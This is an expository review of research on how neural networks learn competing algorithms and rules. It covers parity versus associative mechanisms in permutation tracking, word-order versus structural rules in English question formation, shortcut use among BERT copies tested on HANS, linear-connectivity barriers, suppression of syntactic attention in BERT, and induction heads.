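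A network can find parity just by counting swaps, regardless of when they happen. The exact order of the objects depends on the sequence of moves. If the second move in the table came first, the objects would end up as BAC instead of ACB, but parity would still be odd.

Knowing parity halves the number of possible orders. With three objects, six orders become three, so the accuracy of a random guess rises from 1/6 to 1/3. With five objects, 120 orders become 60, and accuracy rises only from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. The training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, falls by about 0.69 in both cases (from 1.79 to 1.10 and from 4.79 to 4.09). A model tracking five objects can therefore show a clear drop in loss while its accuracy barely changes.

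A model with 33 per cent accuracy has clearly not learned the full rule. It is harder to tell what a model has learned when its accuracy approaches 100 per cent, because it may still rely partly on parity.

### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues described four algorithms that a transformer might use to give the order after every move.

In the sequential algorithm, each layer applies one more move, so 100 moves would take about 100 layers, but the model in most of the experiments had twelve.

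The parallel algorithm needs a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. For three objects, every move is equivalent to zero or more rotations (each bringing the last object to the front), sometimes followed by a swap of the first two objects. The network first finds the parity at every position. It then adds up the rotations modulo 3, counting a rotation as −1 if an odd number of swaps came before it. In the example, the second move is a rotation, and the third is a rotation followed by a swap. Both rotations come after one swap, so they add up to −2, which is 1 modulo 3. The final parity is odd, so the four moves are equivalent to one rotation and then one swap, which turn ABC into CAB and then ACB. Because this calculation requires parity, a network that learns parity early has not necessarily gone wrong.

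The associative algorithm merges moves before applying them. In the first layer, each position combines its own move with the one before. In the example, the first two moves together swap the first and last objects, and the other two amount to a rotation. The second layer combines these two results, which again gives ACB. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Until the last merge, the activations represent combined moves, not the current order of the objects.

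In the parity-associative algorithm, the early layers find parity by counting. The later layers find the remaining information, such as which of the three odd orders is correct, by merging moves over spans that double in length. Li and colleagues do not determine how the network merges the moves. They suspect the method is brittle and may depend partly on memorisation.

Before reporting experiments, their paper sets out what probes and activation patching should show for each algorithm. One probe tests whether the exact order can be read from a layer's activations, and another tests whether parity can. For the patching test, the researchers change the first move of a sequence, run the model on this corrupted version, and restore the original activations at one layer for an opening stretch. They then check whether the original answer comes back.

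| Algorithm | Exact order readable | Parity readable | Stretch to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | For one more move per layer | For one more move per layer, or not at all | One move longer per layer |
| Parallel | For all moves after a fixed number of layers | For all moves after a fixed number of layers | Whole sequence after those layers |
| Associative | For twice as many moves per layer | For twice as many moves per layer, or not at all | Twice as long per layer |
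| Parity-associative | For twice as many moves per layer | For all moves after a few layers | Twice as long per layer if both answers have the same parity; otherwise the whole sequence after a few layers |

Earlier research had suggested the first three algorithms, but Li and colleagues knew of no precedent for the parity-associative one. They may have devised it after finding models that fitted none of the others. If so, its match with the main results is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, though some of their more detailed checks could still have contradicted it.

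### Two kinds of trained model

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 moves for each version of the task, one with three objects and one with five. They trained on 90 per cent of the sequences and kept the rest for analysis. Even with three objects there are 6¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a model could not succeed by memorising them. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, pretrained on a large collection of text. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and several GPT-2 models, some pretrained and some from scratch, with up to twelve orderings of the data.

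The results formed two broad clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Each model fell into the same cluster under the probes as under the patching tests. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm, even for three objects, where a parallel solution exists.

The researchers found more specific evidence for the parity-associative account when they separated the patching results by parity. If the original and corrupted sequences led to orders of the same parity, restoring a short opening stretch was enough in the early layers, and the length needed grew exponentially with depth. If the parities differed, restoring such a stretch after the early layers gave an answer with the wrong parity. Associative models showed the same exponential pattern in both cases. A probe at about the second layer of a parity-associative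 model assigned the correct order of three objects a probability of 1/3, as expected if the layer held only parity.

The researchers also examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier positions a transformer uses information from. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones. With three objects, the highest score was 90 per cent in a parity-associative model and 3 per cent in an associative one. With five objects, the figures were 84 and 6 per cent.

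In some associative models, the parity probe failed at every layer, even though another probe could recover the exact order, which determines parity. These models therefore contained the information needed to determine parity, but the parity probe's failure still helps distinguish the two kinds of model.

Parity-associative models learned parity for all 100 positions before they learned the exact order. Associative models improved on both together, answering correctly on increasingly long sequences, and tended to learn faster and reach a lower loss. These patterns appeared early enough for Li and colleagues to classify models after 10,000 training steps, roughly 7 per cent of a full run.

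### What determines the mechanism

Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism, and those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether pretrained or not. Changing only the order of the training data could lead a model to learn the other mechanism.

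Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it to predict only the parity of a sequence. Models trained this way later became parity-associative, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended towards the associative algorithm. A feature that a model has already learned can therefore shape its later solution, even though the later task rewards only the exact order.

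Another preliminary task had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues generated documents from the six symbols for permutations of three objects, making some symbols more common in some documents than in others. Models that first learned to predict the next symbol in these documents always became associative, although the documents contained no information about combining permutations. Control documents of uniformly random symbols did not change the proportions of the two mechanisms, so the effect came from the statistical structure of the original documents, not just from extra training on the symbols. The experiment does not explain why that structure discourages the use of parity.

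The effect of ordinary pretraining may depend on how the task is presented. The conference version of *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* adds an experiment with English instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3". In this experiment, the pretrained Pythia model looked parity-associative, and the one trained from scratch looked more like an associative model. This is the reverse of the usual pattern with symbols.

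### When training stops at parity

Some models never progress beyond parity on long sequences. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 permutations. The models were mostly right on the first few moves. On later moves, they almost always got the parity right, but they got the exact order right only about as often as if they had guessed among the orders with that parity, which is 1/3 of the time for three objects, 1/12 for four and 1/60 for five. After five million training steps, one model of four objects reliably tracked about nine moves. After move 16, it got the parity right 99.7 per cent of the time but the exact order only 8.3 per cent.

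Changing the order of the earlier moves hardly affected these models' predictions. Zhang and Li proved that, for three or more moves, parity is the only thing about the final order that a predictor can always recover if it knows the moves but not their sequence. They also proved that, as random sequences get longer, such a predictor's best possible accuracy approaches 1/3 for three objects, and the corresponding fractions for four and five.

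Parity is only one kind of partial solution. The twelve even permutations of four objects all have the same parity, so parity cannot distinguish them. They fall into three groups of four, and a network can find the right group without using the order of the moves. A transformer identified the group 99.96 per cent of the time and the exact permutation 24.98 per cent of the time. The 60 even permutations of five objects have no such groups, and the transformers stayed at chance on them.

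Models do not always learn parity first, even on the same task. One recurrent network, which processes its input one move at a time, learned to track five objects perfectly without any parity stage that Zhang and Li could detect. It narrowed the 120 possible orders to 24, then six, then two.

Depth may be one reason the small transformers got stuck, since four layers of merging can cover at most 16 moves. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers with more layers could track longer sequences before their accuracy collapsed. Depth is probably not the whole explanation for three objects, because a constant number of layers is enough in principle in that case.

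### Does a shallow solution count as the intended rule?

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) explains why transformers can solve such tasks without simulating every step. An automaton is a system with a finite number of states in which each input changes the state by a fixed rule. A transformer can simulate any automaton by merging changes in pairs, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. For many automata, including the one for three objects, a constant number of layers is enough. For five objects, a constant number is not enough unless two classes of computational problems that researchers believe to be different are the same.

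Liu and colleagues call all these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than steps. Unlike a shortcut in the usual sense, such a solution can be exactly right on every input of a given length. In their experiments on 19 automata, transformers with enough layers exceeded 99 per cent held-out accuracy on sequences of length 100. These results were the best of 20 runs for each setting, and training was often unstable.

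A learned version of an exact method may still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to track the parity of random bits, half of them ones on average. The transformers' accuracy fell when the proportion of ones changed, and was worse for counts that had been rare in training. A recurrent network remained perfectly accurate in all these tests. The results suggest that the transformers counted the ones and had memorised which counts were even. Among 100 random bits, the number of ones lies between 35 and 65 about 99.8 per cent of the time, so ordinary held-out sequences rarely test other counts at the last position.

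Both kinds of model that Li and colleagues trained were almost perfect up to about the training length and much less accurate beyond it. Associative models generally stayed accurate on somewhat longer sequences. As sequences grew, parity-associative models got the exact order wrong first and parity wrong later, while associative models began to get both wrong at the same length. Testing on longer sequences can therefore help to distinguish the mechanisms, because only the parity-associative one should produce wrong orders that still have the right parity.

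In another experiment, Li and colleagues found a similar difference within the original 100 moves. They trained five GPT-2 models on sequences whose length they increased in stages. After training on 25 moves, all five were perfectly accurate at that length. The two that became associative could already handle 50 moves, while the three that became parity-associative could not.

The failures also show how much the trained models differ from the algorithms used to describe them. With twelve layers, the associative algorithm could in principle merge 4,096 moves, so a lack of depth does not explain why a model fails soon after 100 moves. Li and colleagues say that the expected probe and patching results are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a model to be using the corresponding algorithm. The tests show where information about the moves is available and how it travels through the layers, but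 not that each merge follows a general rule for combining permutations.

Failure on longer sequences is not conclusive either, because the model may have learned to combine moves but be unable to handle unfamiliar positions. When Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions during training, their transformers did better on longer inputs, though still not perfectly. Small changes in the task can also affect performance on longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares recognising strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* with recognising strings built from *ab* and *aabb*. Although the tasks look almost the same, transformers handled longer strings much better on one than on the other, and earlier theory did not explain why.

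If the intended rule is to give the correct order after any sequence of up to 100 moves, both kinds of model appear to have learned it, and it does not matter that neither applies the moves one at a time. Neither kind learned a rule that works for any number of moves. Writing out the intermediate results brings a transformer closer to that general rule. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to do this for parity, with a bias towards recent positions, and its accuracy stayed perfect on longer inputs. He, Fan and colleagues found that small transformers could combine permutations at every length tested, up to 128, when the models wrote the running result after each move. When the researchers erased these results, accuracy fell to chance.

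Larger language models may track changes differently when the task is in ordinary English. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models including CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on descriptions of objects being put into boxes, removed or moved. Probes at the end of CodeLlama's input could tell with nearly 90 per cent accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the box in question, but could locate objects across all the boxes less than 30 per cent of the time. The models gathered the relevant statements in parallel once the question made clear which box mattered, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of every box. When an object was removed, they tagged it in a way that made them less likely to name it, whichever box it was in. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict errors that existing tests had missed, then confirmed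 them in the models' answers.

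## Forming English questions: word order or sentence structure

A model that tracks only parity gets most of the exact orders wrong, so its low score on an ordinary test reveals that it hasn't learned the full task. But a network trained to turn English statements into yes/no questions can follow the wrong rule and still score 100 per cent on held-out data.

### Two rules and the sentences that separate them

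To form a yes/no question, English speakers move an auxiliary verb, such as *will* or *can*, to the front. "The girl will dance" becomes "Will the girl dance?" A learner who had met only simple sentences might conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The correct rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires working out where the subject ends.

| Statement | Word-order rule: move the first auxiliary | Structural rule: move the main clause's auxiliary |
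|---|---|---|
| The girl will meet the boy who can sing. | Will the girl meet the boy who can sing? | Will the girl meet the boy who can sing? |
| The girl who can sing will meet the boy. | Can the girl who sing will meet the boy? | Will the girl who can sing meet the boy? |

The second statement is a conflict input. The relative clause "who can sing" interrupts the main clause and puts another auxiliary first.

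The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate preference for rules based on structure, because they all learn the structural rule yet rarely hear questions of the second kind. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested whether neural networks have such a preference. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words. A marker after each statement indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. Statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared in training only with the copy marker. The training data therefore included the structure that separates the rules, but both rules gave the right answer to every training question.

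The researchers scored only the first word of each output on the conflict inputs, because most networks made other mistakes later in the sentence. Nearly all outputs began with one of the two auxiliaries in the statement, so a low score meant that the network was following the word-order rule rather than failing in some other way.

They trained 100 networks of each design, most of them recurrent. With LSTM units, a standard type, the median network moved the correct auxiliary on at most 5 per cent of conflict inputs. With the similar GRU units, the median was 78 per cent under one form of attention and 17 per cent under another. In one of the simpler designs, scores ranged from 17 to 90 per cent when only the seed changed. GRU networks learned either rule perfectly when the training questions included examples that distinguished the two, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failures.

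A second task showed that a good score on questions might not mean a network had learned to rely on sentence structure in general. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present, turning "my zebra by the yaks swam" into "my zebra by the yaks swims". Every ordinary recurrent design, including those that had done well on questions, made the verb agree with the nearest noun ("yaks swim"). Only a network whose computation followed each sentence's correct grammatical tree, which the researchers supplied, used structure in both tasks.

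### A change that held-out accuracy does not show

Transformers also favoured word order in early experiments. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) reported a strong preference for it and concluded that the architecture has no useful bias towards syntax. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attributed this result partly to researchers stopping training once held-out accuracy levelled off. Murty and colleagues trained transformers with two to ten layers on the same kind of data for 300,000 steps, using ten seeds for each depth. At the best depth, average accuracy on the conflict inputs rose from below 40 per cent at the usual stopping point to between 80 and 90 per cent at the end.

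They called this structural grokking, but it differs from grokking in modular addition, where the late change appeared in held-out accuracy. In the question task, held-out accuracy was already at its ceiling and stayed there while the network switched from one rule to another, so the change was visible only on conflict inputs.

Transformers of intermediate depth succeeded with most seeds, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues looked for an internal sign of success by measuring how closely a tree-structured network could imitate each transformer's computation. The imitation was closest at the depth that generalised best. However, the best-fitting trees came to resemble the correct grammatical ones even in transformers that failed on conflict inputs, so a tree-like computation was not enough to show that a network used the structural rule.

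Scoring only the first word overstates how well the networks form questions. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, also measured the probability of complete outputs. Their plain transformer was more likely to begin with the correct auxiliary than with the wrong one, yet it assigned a higher probability to the complete word-order question than to the complete correct one. Since a word-order question begins with the wrong auxiliary, many outputs that began correctly must have gone wrong later. When they added a stack, a last-in, first-out memory suited to nested clauses, the transformer produced the whole correct question 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 0 per cent typical of earlier work. It still favoured the nearest noun in the tense task.

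A network could score perfectly on these conflict inputs without using a tree. McCoy and colleagues' grammar places at most one relative clause on the subject, so the network could move the second auxiliary if a word like "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary, and otherwise move the first. This rule would fail on "The girl who can see the boy who must leave will dance", because it would move the second auxiliary, "must", instead of "will".

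### How the copied sentences decide the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the rule a network learned depended on the statements it only had to copy. They trained six-layer transformers from 50 seeds on three versions of the data, all with the same questions. In the first version, every copied statement had a relative clause inside it, after the subject (centre embedding). In the second, relative clauses came only at the end. The third had no copying. Every run reached 100 per cent on held-out data. Most networks trained on the first version learned the structural rule, but none trained on the other two did.

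Copying can have this effect because the transformer learns to predict every next word, including those in the statement itself. In "the keys that open the cabinet are", the nearest noun is singular but the verb is plural. To predict such verbs well, a network has to connect them with the subject before the clause. According to Qin and colleagues, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers learned the structural rule only when they were trained to predict every next word, which fits this explanation.

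Small changes to the mixture had large effects. In a set of 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements, replacing 1 per cent of the centre-embedded statements with the other kind sharply lowered the median score on conflict inputs. When 99 per cent of the statements were of the other kind, the runs consistently scored 0 per cent, meaning that the networks applied the word-order rule every time. Removing the last 1 per cent of centre-embedded statements raised the score to about 25 per cent, which is the level of random guessing and meant that the networks were following neither rule.

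Qin and colleagues also tested each run every 2,000 steps during training. On the original data, accuracy on the conflict inputs fell to 0 per cent in every run once the training loss had converged, and it began to rise in some runs only after that. In many runs it fluctuated while held-out accuracy stayed perfect. The researchers measured this instability as the average absolute change in conflict accuracy between consecutive tests. Whatever the data mixture, runs with little instability ended at either 0 or 100 per cent, and intermediate scores came from runs that were still fluctuating. A network that scored high at one checkpoint could therefore follow the other rule a few thousand steps later.

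However, networks that trained stably had not always learned a general rule. When the copied statements had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, training was steady but the networks did not settle on either rule. Networks trained with a single centre-embedded structure applied the structural rule to similar sentences but answered at random on very different ones. With five to 20 structures, training became unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the structural rule. If the conflict inputs had all resembled the copied sentences, the networks trained on the least varied statements would have appeared to have learned the rule.

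Researchers disagree about why networks learn the structural rule at all. Ahuja and colleagues argued from a Bayesian comparison that it is the simpler description of the data. Qin and colleagues object that this does not explain why networks learn the word-order rule first or why runs with different random seeds end differently. In their account, some training sentences favour one rule and some the other, and the late change occurs only when both kinds are present. According to DuSell and Cotterell's comparison, replications by Ahuja and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues both found lower conflict accuracy after long training than Murty and colleagues originally reported.

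These experiments all used artificial sentences, whereas Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained models on 10 to 100 million words of transcribed speech, subtitles and simple writing, roughly what a child might encounter. They tested question formation and three other constructions for which linguists consider the evidence children get too thin. The neural models did better than chance with only 10 million words, but improved less than children do as the amount of language grew. Building in biases improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with these constructions. Doing better than chance is a much weaker result than the all-or-nothing commitment in the artificial task, and natural text does contain some examples that settle which rule is correct, which Yang and colleagues put at 0.22 per cent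 for question formation.

### What an average hides

When runs divide into two groups, their average may not describe any of them. Zhao and colleagues, who found such groups in their work on addition and exam questions, also trained transformers to form questions, with 80 seeds per condition and 600,000 steps per run. When the share of centre-embedded statements reached 10 per cent, the mean score on conflict inputs jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent. At that share, individual runs scored either 0 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent. The mean jumped because more runs learned the structural rule.

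Means can also hide a real difference. With 90 per cent centre-embedded statements, nearly all three-layer transformers scored around 70 per cent, while most six-layer transformers scored 100 and some scored 0. If seven in ten of the six-layer transformers had scored 100 and the rest 0, both depths would have had a mean of around 70 per cent, and a chart of means would have shown no effect of depth. Yet the three-layer transformers applied neither rule consistently, while the six-layer ones nearly always applied one or the other.

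Training curves averaged over seeds are just as ambiguous. Murty and colleagues described the late improvement as gradual, but their curve was a mean over ten seeds. If ten runs each switched abruptly from 0 to 100 per cent at different times, the mean would climb in steps of ten points and look fairly smooth. It would also look smooth if the runs rose and fell at different times. Only the curves for individual runs show whether a network changed suddenly, slowly or more than once.

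The addition experiments showed that a scaling curve with one run per model size can jump even when the chance of success rises gradually. Such a curve can also overstate the size a task requires. In those experiments, the smallest networks to succeed had only three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed whose scores jumped with network size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. In some size ranges, larger networks had a lower mean score because fewer of them succeeded, although the successful ones did not get worse.

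The two groups are not always this distinct. Qin and colleagues saw them clearly only after excluding the unstable runs. Zhao and colleagues trained for twice as long, which may have given more runs time to settle.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The artificial question task was built to be ambiguous, but ordinary language data can also fit more than one rule. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Answering "implies" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first is correct for many pairs, but it fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

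McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS in 2019 to catch this shortcut and two related ones. A model using one of the related shortcuts accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence as a valid inference. A model using the other accepts any complete grammatical unit, so it would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". For each shortcut, HANS includes examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and conflict inputs where it gives the wrong one.

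In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used HANS to compare 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT. They trained each copy further on MNLI, a standard inference dataset. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On HANS pairs that swapped subject and object, such as the doctor and the lawyer, they scored from 0 to 66 per cent. Across all inputs where the word-overlap shortcut gave the wrong answer, they scored from 5 to 55 per cent, with a mean of 28. Every copy scored at least 93 per cent where the shortcut gave the right answer.

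The copies relied on shortcuts to different degrees and did not divide cleanly into those using a shortcut and those using the intended rule. On the overlap conflicts, even the best copy scored only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between "implies" and "does not imply". On passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" paired with "The student stopped the doctor", no copy scored above 4 per cent. A researcher who trained one copy and tested only subject-object swaps could have concluded, depending on the seed, either that BERT ignores word order or that it takes some account of it.

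### The path between two sets of weights

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a way to separate these copies without using conflict inputs. They took the weights *A* and *B* of two copies and built networks in between by averaging every weight in the same proportion:

*W* = α*A* + (1 − α)*B*, with α between 0 and 1.

They then measured the loss of these mixed networks on ordinary MNLI examples. If the weights of *A* and *B* work in compatible ways, the mixtures should perform about as well as the originals. If the loss rises in the middle, there is a barrier between them. The height of the barrier at α is the loss of the mixture minus the weighted average of the original losses, αL(*A*) + (1 − α)L(*B*). For each pair, the researchers recorded the highest barrier on any stretch of the path and grouped the copies by these values.

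The 100 copies formed two groups, the smaller with 12 members. Mixtures of copies from the same group generally worked well, but there were barriers between the groups. On the overlap conflicts in HANS, the larger group averaged 30.1 per cent and the smaller 9.6 per cent. Barriers in the training loss also predicted the HANS scores, so researchers could use the method to detect a difference before anyone had thought of the right conflict inputs.

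The method did not identify the intended rule. Copies in the larger group used grammar more, but tended to use the shortcut that accepts any complete grammatical unit. Copies in the smaller group treated sentences more like unordered collections of words, which sometimes kept them from making the larger group's mistake. Juneja and colleagues needed HANS to find out how each group behaved.

How well the groups match behaviour is also debatable. HANS scores in the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so much of the variation lay within that group. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the match when it describes dividing the copies by HANS score and by barriers as essentially equivalent. The groups also differed slightly on the standard test, MNLI, averaging 84.4 and 83.9 per cent. Juneja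 and colleagues considered whether general quality could explain the split, but the groups overlapped more on MNLI than on HANS.

A barrier is weaker evidence of different mechanisms when networks start from different random weights. They could use the same mechanism with their units in a different order, and averaging mismatched units would still create a barrier. This is less likely for the BERT copies because they shared their pretrained weights, and trying to match up their units did not produce a rearrangement that helped. The absence of a barrier also does not prove that two networks share a mechanism.

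The same method divided models that judged whether two questions were paraphrases. As training continued, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the group that generalised better, but those well inside the other group became more firmly part of it. More training would not have helped them as it helped some of the question-forming transformers. Among 48 models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, only one fell outside the main group, and it generalised better than the rest. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, showed no clear groups on MNLI, even though barriers of similar height separated some of its copies. It also did significantly better on the overlap conflicts.

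## Attention to syntax: blocking a change during training to test its role

The copies of BERT that relied on grammar to different degrees were compared only after training, so the comparison couldn't show what their grammatical ability had developed from. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from scratch and saw an internal structure appear just before the model's grammar improved. They then interfered with training to test whether the improvement depended on that structure.

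### Heads that follow grammatical links

BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the word "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds", so "ugly" and "builds" both help BERT guess "nests" when it is hidden. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in such grammatical links. One might attend from nouns to their adjectives and another from objects to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

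To calculate the attachment score, the researchers took the heads whose attention best followed each kind of grammatical link between words and used them to analyze the grammar of newspaper text. The score is the share of words linked to the right word. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

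In all three of their ordinary runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of this fall and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy turned upwards a little later, while the loss was still falling. Continuous versions of both measures changed just as abruptly, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the jumps.

This order suggests that the structure helps the ability develop, but something else that changed in the same 10,000 steps could have produced both. Comparing finished models did not support this explanation either, since the attachment score was unrelated to both the loss and BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models trained from different seeds. But all 25 had trained normally, so the comparison could not show what happens without the structure.

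### Penalising the structure

Chen and colleagues controlled the structure by adding a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ γ(*i*, *j*)

The sum runs over pairs of words that an automatic parser links, and γ(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention along grammatical links and a negative λ rewards it. The results below are averages over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. The researchers trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

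| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither the spike in attention nor the later rise in grammatical ability clearly appeared. BLiMP accuracy was still low at 300,000 steps, although by then it varied more between runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but this is too strong for BLiMP as a whole, because the suppressed models still scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

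An intervention on training can also change more than its target. The extra term competes with the task of predicting words, so it might have lowered the grammar scores by making the models worse at everything. But the promoted models had the highest loss and the lowest GLUE score of the four groups, and their BLiMP accuracy still matched that of ordinary models. General damage therefore doesn't explain why the suppressed models did badly on grammar.

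A narrower side effect is harder to rule out. The penalty discourages every head from passing information directly between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. The suppressed models may have failed because the penalty was still hindering this transfer, whether or not specialised heads would have helped. One way to check is to switch the penalty off partway through training.

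### A competing strategy

When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the structure appeared earlier and with a larger spike than in ordinary training. At 100,000 steps, these models had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones but were not significantly better on GLUE or BLiMP. The advantage in loss had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

The behavior of the models with permanent suppression may explain the early benefit. Their loss curve bent at about step 6,000, long before the steep fall in ordinary training, and for a while they predicted words better than ordinary models did. They improved first at using long stretches of context and later at using short ones, and their attention depended less on how close a word was. Chen and colleagues infer that these models relied on the general content of a passage, and that this strategy competes with syntactic attention. A short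 period of suppression would then let the content strategy develop first without preventing the syntactic one from developing later.

Models released during the bend at step 6,000 ended up worst on every measure. Those released well after the bend never showed the usual spike in syntactic attention. These patterns stayed largely the same when every model trained for 50,000 steps after its release, so they didn't arise only because some models had less time to recover.

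The models released late from the penalty also complicate the claim that the structure is necessary. They did not show the spike, but Chen and colleagues report only limited drops in these models' scores, including those on BLiMP. After the penalty was removed, the structure may have developed slowly, or the models may have performed well with less of it. Grammatical ability apparently doesn't require the structure to appear suddenly, and some of the deficit in permanently suppressed models may have come from the penalty itself.

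### Removing a part and preventing it from forming

Disabling the syntactic heads in a finished BERT would have taken much less computation than retraining it, but Barez and colleagues point out that such a test only shows whether a model needs a component at that checkpoint. The ability may have developed without the component, and other parts of the network may since have adapted to its output. Removing it would then disrupt the whole network, even if it no longer did anything useful. Chen and colleagues compare such a component to a vestigial organ.

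If training prevents the component from forming, the rest of the network never adapts to it. If the ability then fails to develop, and the controls rule out side effects, then under those training conditions the ability depends on the component forming.

If the ability develops despite the block, the result is less informative about ordinary training. The network may have developed it another way, much as a preliminary exercise could steer permutation-tracking models towards parity. An ordinary network could still be using the component that the researchers blocked.

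### Induction heads and a coincidence in time

Researchers have had a similar argument about induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". In general, it completes A B … A with B, whatever A and B are. This normally takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to a token with that mark and copies it.

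Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads provide most of a language model's in-context learning, its ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens. During the same period, induction heads formed, the overall loss curve showed a bump, and the pattern of losses on individual tokens changed direction. None of this happened in models with one layer.

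The models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book changed as one would expect from copying. The models became better at completing later mentions of "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Two changes that coincide across dozens of models are unlikely to do so by chance, but they can have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest that models may learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.

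They therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current token's query with a key from each earlier token. In the altered models, each key was a mixture:

new key of token *j* = *m* · (key of token *j*) + (1 − *m*) · (key of token *j* − 1)

Each head learns its own *m*, between 0 and 1. A token's key now carries information about the token before it, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and in deeper models the jump came earlier. This is better evidence than the coincidence, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect changed too. However, any mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens can also use the mixed keys. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and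 weak for large ones.

### Taking away the reason to copy

The measure was also a problem because text is full of repetition, so a model that only learns to copy will predict the 500th token much better than the 50th. But in-context learning also includes tasks whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo".

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) separated the two by removing the incentive to copy. They trained language models with a billion parameters and excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same text (32 per cent of all tokens). Accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66 per cent lower than in an ordinary model. Only one head ever scored above 80 per cent on the test for induction-like attention, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary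 model, and the sudden change in the loss measure disappeared.

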